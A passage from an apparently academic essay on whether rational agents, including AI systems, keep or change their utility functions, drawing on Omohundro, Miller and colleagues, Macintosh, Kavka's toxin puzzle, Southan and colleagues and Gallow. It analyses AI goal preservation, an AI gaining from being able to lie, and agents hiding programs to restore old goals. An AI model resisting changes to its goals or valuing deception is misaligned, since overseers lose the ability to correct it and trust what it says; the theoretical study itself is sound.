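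The machine's later choices depend on its new function. Suppose the rival breaks down the next day, and the machine could return to its old function and make 100 paperclips and no staples. The compromise function values that at 50 and carrying on at ½ × 70 + ½ × 60 = 65, so the machine carries on. Its original function would have ranked "switch, then switch back when it's safe" above switching for good, but once the machine has switched, it no longer prefers to switch back. It couldn't have committed to returning either, because a rival who can read its function would have seen the commitment.

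Omohundro gives other cases of this kind. A defeated military system may accept new goals that keep some of its old ones, since the alternative is destruction. A very poor system may accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting an advertiser's products. These systems end up ranking complete outcomes differently, so their terminal values have changed, and they made the change because it served their old terminal values.

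### Promises, castles and drift

An agent may also change its utility function to make a promise credible. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice. Suppose her being nice is worth 10 to the AI, and giving the reward lowers its utility by 3. Once Alice has been nice, the AI does better by keeping the reward. Alice can predict this, so she isn't nice and the AI gets nothing. If the AI visibly adds a penalty of 5 to its utility function for breaking the promise, it will give her the reward and be left with 7. It needs no special resolve to carry out the original plan, because by then it prefers to give the reward.

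Concern for its reputation might have kept the AI honest without any change to its utility function, but Miller and colleagues think this works less well for agents that can edit themselves. An agent that has cheated can win back trust by giving itself a dislike of cheating. It therefore has less to lose from a bad reputation, and others have less reason to expect that concern for its reputation will keep it honest.

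Complete honesty can also be a disadvantage. Suppose an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. These outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 8 to the AI. An AI that can't lie will announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one, and it gets 5 on average. An AI known to be capable of lying can't convince the attacker of anything, so it gets 8. An AI that knew it would have to defend castles therefore wouldn't choose a utility function that forbade all lies.

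In these cases the agent changes once. A series of changes, each of which it approves, can take it somewhere that its first function ranks last. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. They form an alliance and, to make it binding, both adopt a function that gives half weight to each. Then they meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they come to feel the same way. We can put numbers on the paperclip machine's two decisions:

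| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | By its first function | By the shared function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Join the alliance, with no third machine | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Fight the third machine | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Give in to it | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

The machine joins because 150 is more than 100, later gives in because 100 is more than 40, and ends up hating the only thing it used to want.

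The agent might have joined even if it had foreseen this. If it had known from the start that it had a 1/4 chance of meeting the third machine, and that alone it would make 100 paperclips whether or not they met, joining would still have been worth ¾ × 150 = 112.5. It would have done better to add a clause to the shared function, as Miller and colleagues suggest, forbidding any further change that would be a loss by its first function. With that clause it would fight, and joining would be worth 112.5 + ¼ × 40 = 122.5. But its ally has reason to object, since fighting leaves the ally with 40 thumbtacks instead of 200. In general, an agent's new function gives others less reassurance the more firmly it is tied to the old one.

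An agent could also hide a program that will later restore its old function. Miller and colleagues expect the changed agent to search for such programs and remove them, because restoring the old function would be a disaster according to the new one. They also expect agents in very fierce competition to give up almost all of their original goals in favour of whatever makes others treat them well. This is speculative, since it depends on how well such agents can read one another, but it shows how far goals can move when agents judge every step by the function they have at the time.

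### Giving up a preference in order to satisfy it

The philosopher Duncan Macintosh had defended changes like these for people. In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), he holds that a set of preferences is rational only if no other set would do more to bring about what the agent already prefers. If another set would, the agent should adopt it.

In Macintosh's example, a man wants as many of his neighbour's marbles as he can get. The neighbour is tired of guarding them and offers him five if he comes to want exactly five, so that he'll no longer try to steal the rest. Otherwise he gets none. By his present preference five marbles are better than none, so he should change that preference. In a harder version, the neighbour will give him five only if he comes to *hate* marbles, and will force them on him afterwards. Macintosh thinks he should still change, because his present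 preference favours getting five marbles, even though he'll be unhappy to have them.

After the change, the man would throw the marbles out if he could, so the change serves his earlier preference only because the neighbour won't let him. An agent considering such a bargain has to predict, as the realistic agent does, what its altered self will do with the proceeds.

Macintosh considers the objection that a rational person ought to care about his future preferences too. He replies with the example of a man who would now rather spend his money on films, but knows that at fifty he'll wish he had saved for a house. If the man had to choose by both preferences at once, he would have to rank the films above the house and the house above the films, and nobody can maximise on such a ranking. The man may care now about what he will want at fifty, but this concern is then one of his present preferences.

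Another objection is that a preference someone has given up can't be satisfied, because nobody is left who has it. Macintosh replies with the example of a father who buys life insurance so that his family won't be poor after his death, when he will have no preferences and feel no satisfaction. The purchase is still sensible, so he must have been aiming at his family's security rather than at a future in which he has what he wants. Macintosh distinguishes maximising expected utility, as we now measure it, from maximising the utility we expect to get. Someone who maximised the utility he expected to get would have reason to want only things he was sure to have, much as the hedonistic machine does.

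An agent that changes its utility function to serve its current values may later act against those values, as can happen with deterrence. Suppose a ruler wants as few deaths as possible. An enemy's attack would kill 100 people, and retaliating would kill 1,000 more. The enemy knows she wouldn't retaliate, so there is an even chance of an attack, and she expects 50 deaths. If she came to want revenge and the enemy could tell, the chance of an attack would fall to 1 in 100, and she would expect 0.01 × 1,100 = 11 deaths. By her current preference, she should make the change. But if the attack comes anyway, she will retaliate and kill 1,000 more people, which goes against the preference that led her to change.

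One might doubt that the ruler is still the same woman. Macintosh discusses a case in which Christ would have to acquire the values of Dr Strangelove, and argues that a person survives a change of values if the later values grew rationally out of the earlier ones, as beliefs do when we get new evidence. This may be right about personal identity, but the change in values is just as large, because the ruler now ranks some complete outcomes in the opposite order from before.

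### The toxin again

Macintosh also discusses Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays a man if, at midnight, he intends to drink something unpleasant the next afternoon. Gauthier thinks the man should drink because he planned to, while Macintosh thinks he should change his preferences so that he wants to drink.

If the man values the million at 1,000 and the day's illness at −10, then by his original preferences changing his preferences is worth 990 and not changing them is worth nothing. In the afternoon he drinks because he wants to. He follows his original plan without acting against any preference he then has, so nobody who accepts the ordinary theory of choice can call his drinking irrational. The argument is now about whether it was rational to decide, the evening before, to become someone who wants to drink.

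He could do better still if the new desire wore off at noon, since he would keep the million and stay well. Whether he can arrange this depends on what the billionaire is paying for. In Macintosh's wording, he only has to *want*, by tonight, to drink tomorrow, and a desire that will fade by noon meets this condition. In Kavka's, he has to intend to drink. If he knows at midnight that he will lose the desire by noon, he doesn't expect to drink, so he can hardly intend to. To win Kavka's prize, he therefore needs a desire that lasts until he has finished drinking.

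The driver stranded in the desert could use the same method. If she could make herself want to pay her debts, the stranger would predict that she'd pay, and her expected utility by her original function would rise from 1 to about 98.

Most people will doubt that they could change their preferences on demand. Macintosh thinks preferences may change by themselves once we see the advantage of changing them, as beliefs do when we see evidence. If they don't, he suggests a pill, conditioning, hypnotherapy or a change of company. The idea that preferences will change by themselves seems optimistic. Someone offered a million dollars to want to feel sick will probably want the money without coming to want the sickness. The slower methods are more believable, but they bring back Kruel's worry, because a person who tries to acquire one new desire may pick up others on the way.

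### The timing problem

In all the arguments so far, keeping one's goals is the normal case, and the question is when an agent would depart from it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality favours keeping them at all. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. While the agent still has the goal, it hasn't abandoned it, and once it has abandoned the goal, it no longer needs the means.

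Everyday plans seem to work like this. Suppose a woman means to catch the eight o'clock train and knows she has to leave by half past seven. She is irrational if she stays in her armchair while still meaning to catch it, but not if she gives up the trip, because means-rationality doesn't require her to keep wanting to travel.

The paperclip machine's situation is different, because switching is one of the actions it has to choose between. When it chooses, its function still counts paperclips, and gives 100 to keeping and 0 to switching. Switching is therefore the worse action by the only function the machine has at the time. This is easier to see if the new function takes effect an hour after the machine enters the command. For that hour its function still counts paperclips, and it has just done something that will prevent them.

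The argument of Southan and colleagues therefore seems right about goals that lapse, or that an agent thinks over and drops, as the traveller did with her trip. She didn't decide to stop wanting to travel by comparing how well each possible action would get her to her destination. The argument is much less convincing about an agent that deliberately edits its own utility function, which is the case Everitt and colleagues model.

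A critic quoted in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, thinks it plausible that AI systems will have preferences of the form

E[Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)]

where *V*₀ is what the system values now and *s*ₜ is the state of the world at each later time *t*. Apart from the discounting, this is the realistic agent's sum. A system like this doesn't need a rule of rationality telling it to keep its goals, because it already prefers futures in which someone goes on pursuing them. Another commenter in the discussion suspected that the whole dispute was about words. The agents to worry about, in this commenter's view, are those that want something in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Offered a pill that would make him enjoy killing, Gandhi would refuse it for the sake of the people he might kill, and it wouldn't help to tell him that he'd have no objection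 afterwards.

Some desires do fit Southan and colleagues' account. If Ruth wants ice cream tomorrow, she probably wants it only if she'll still feel like it then. We could assign 1 to futures in which she either has the ice cream or doesn't want it, and 0 to futures in which she wants it and goes without. A harmless pill that removed the craving would then be as good to her as the ice cream. By contrast, her patients' recovery matters just as much to her now whether or not she'll care about it next year. If she took a pill that ended her concern, the loss by her current values would be whatever recoveries it prevented. Before writing a value down, one should therefore ask the agent whether she would want it fulfilled even if she stopped caring about it. If not, the utility function has to include whether she still cares as an input.

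Rationality might also favour goal preservation without requiring it. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to study what an agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were picked at random, and finds a bias towards preserving them. To see how such a bias can arise, suppose an agent will later choose one of three options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 by its present function. If it keeps that function, it will take the best of the three, which is worth 3/4 on average. If it acquires desires unrelated to its present ones, its choice will be worth 1/2 on average by its present function, the same as a random pick. It therefore has a reason to keep its desires, but it would accept the change in return for a benefit worth more than 1/4 by its present function.
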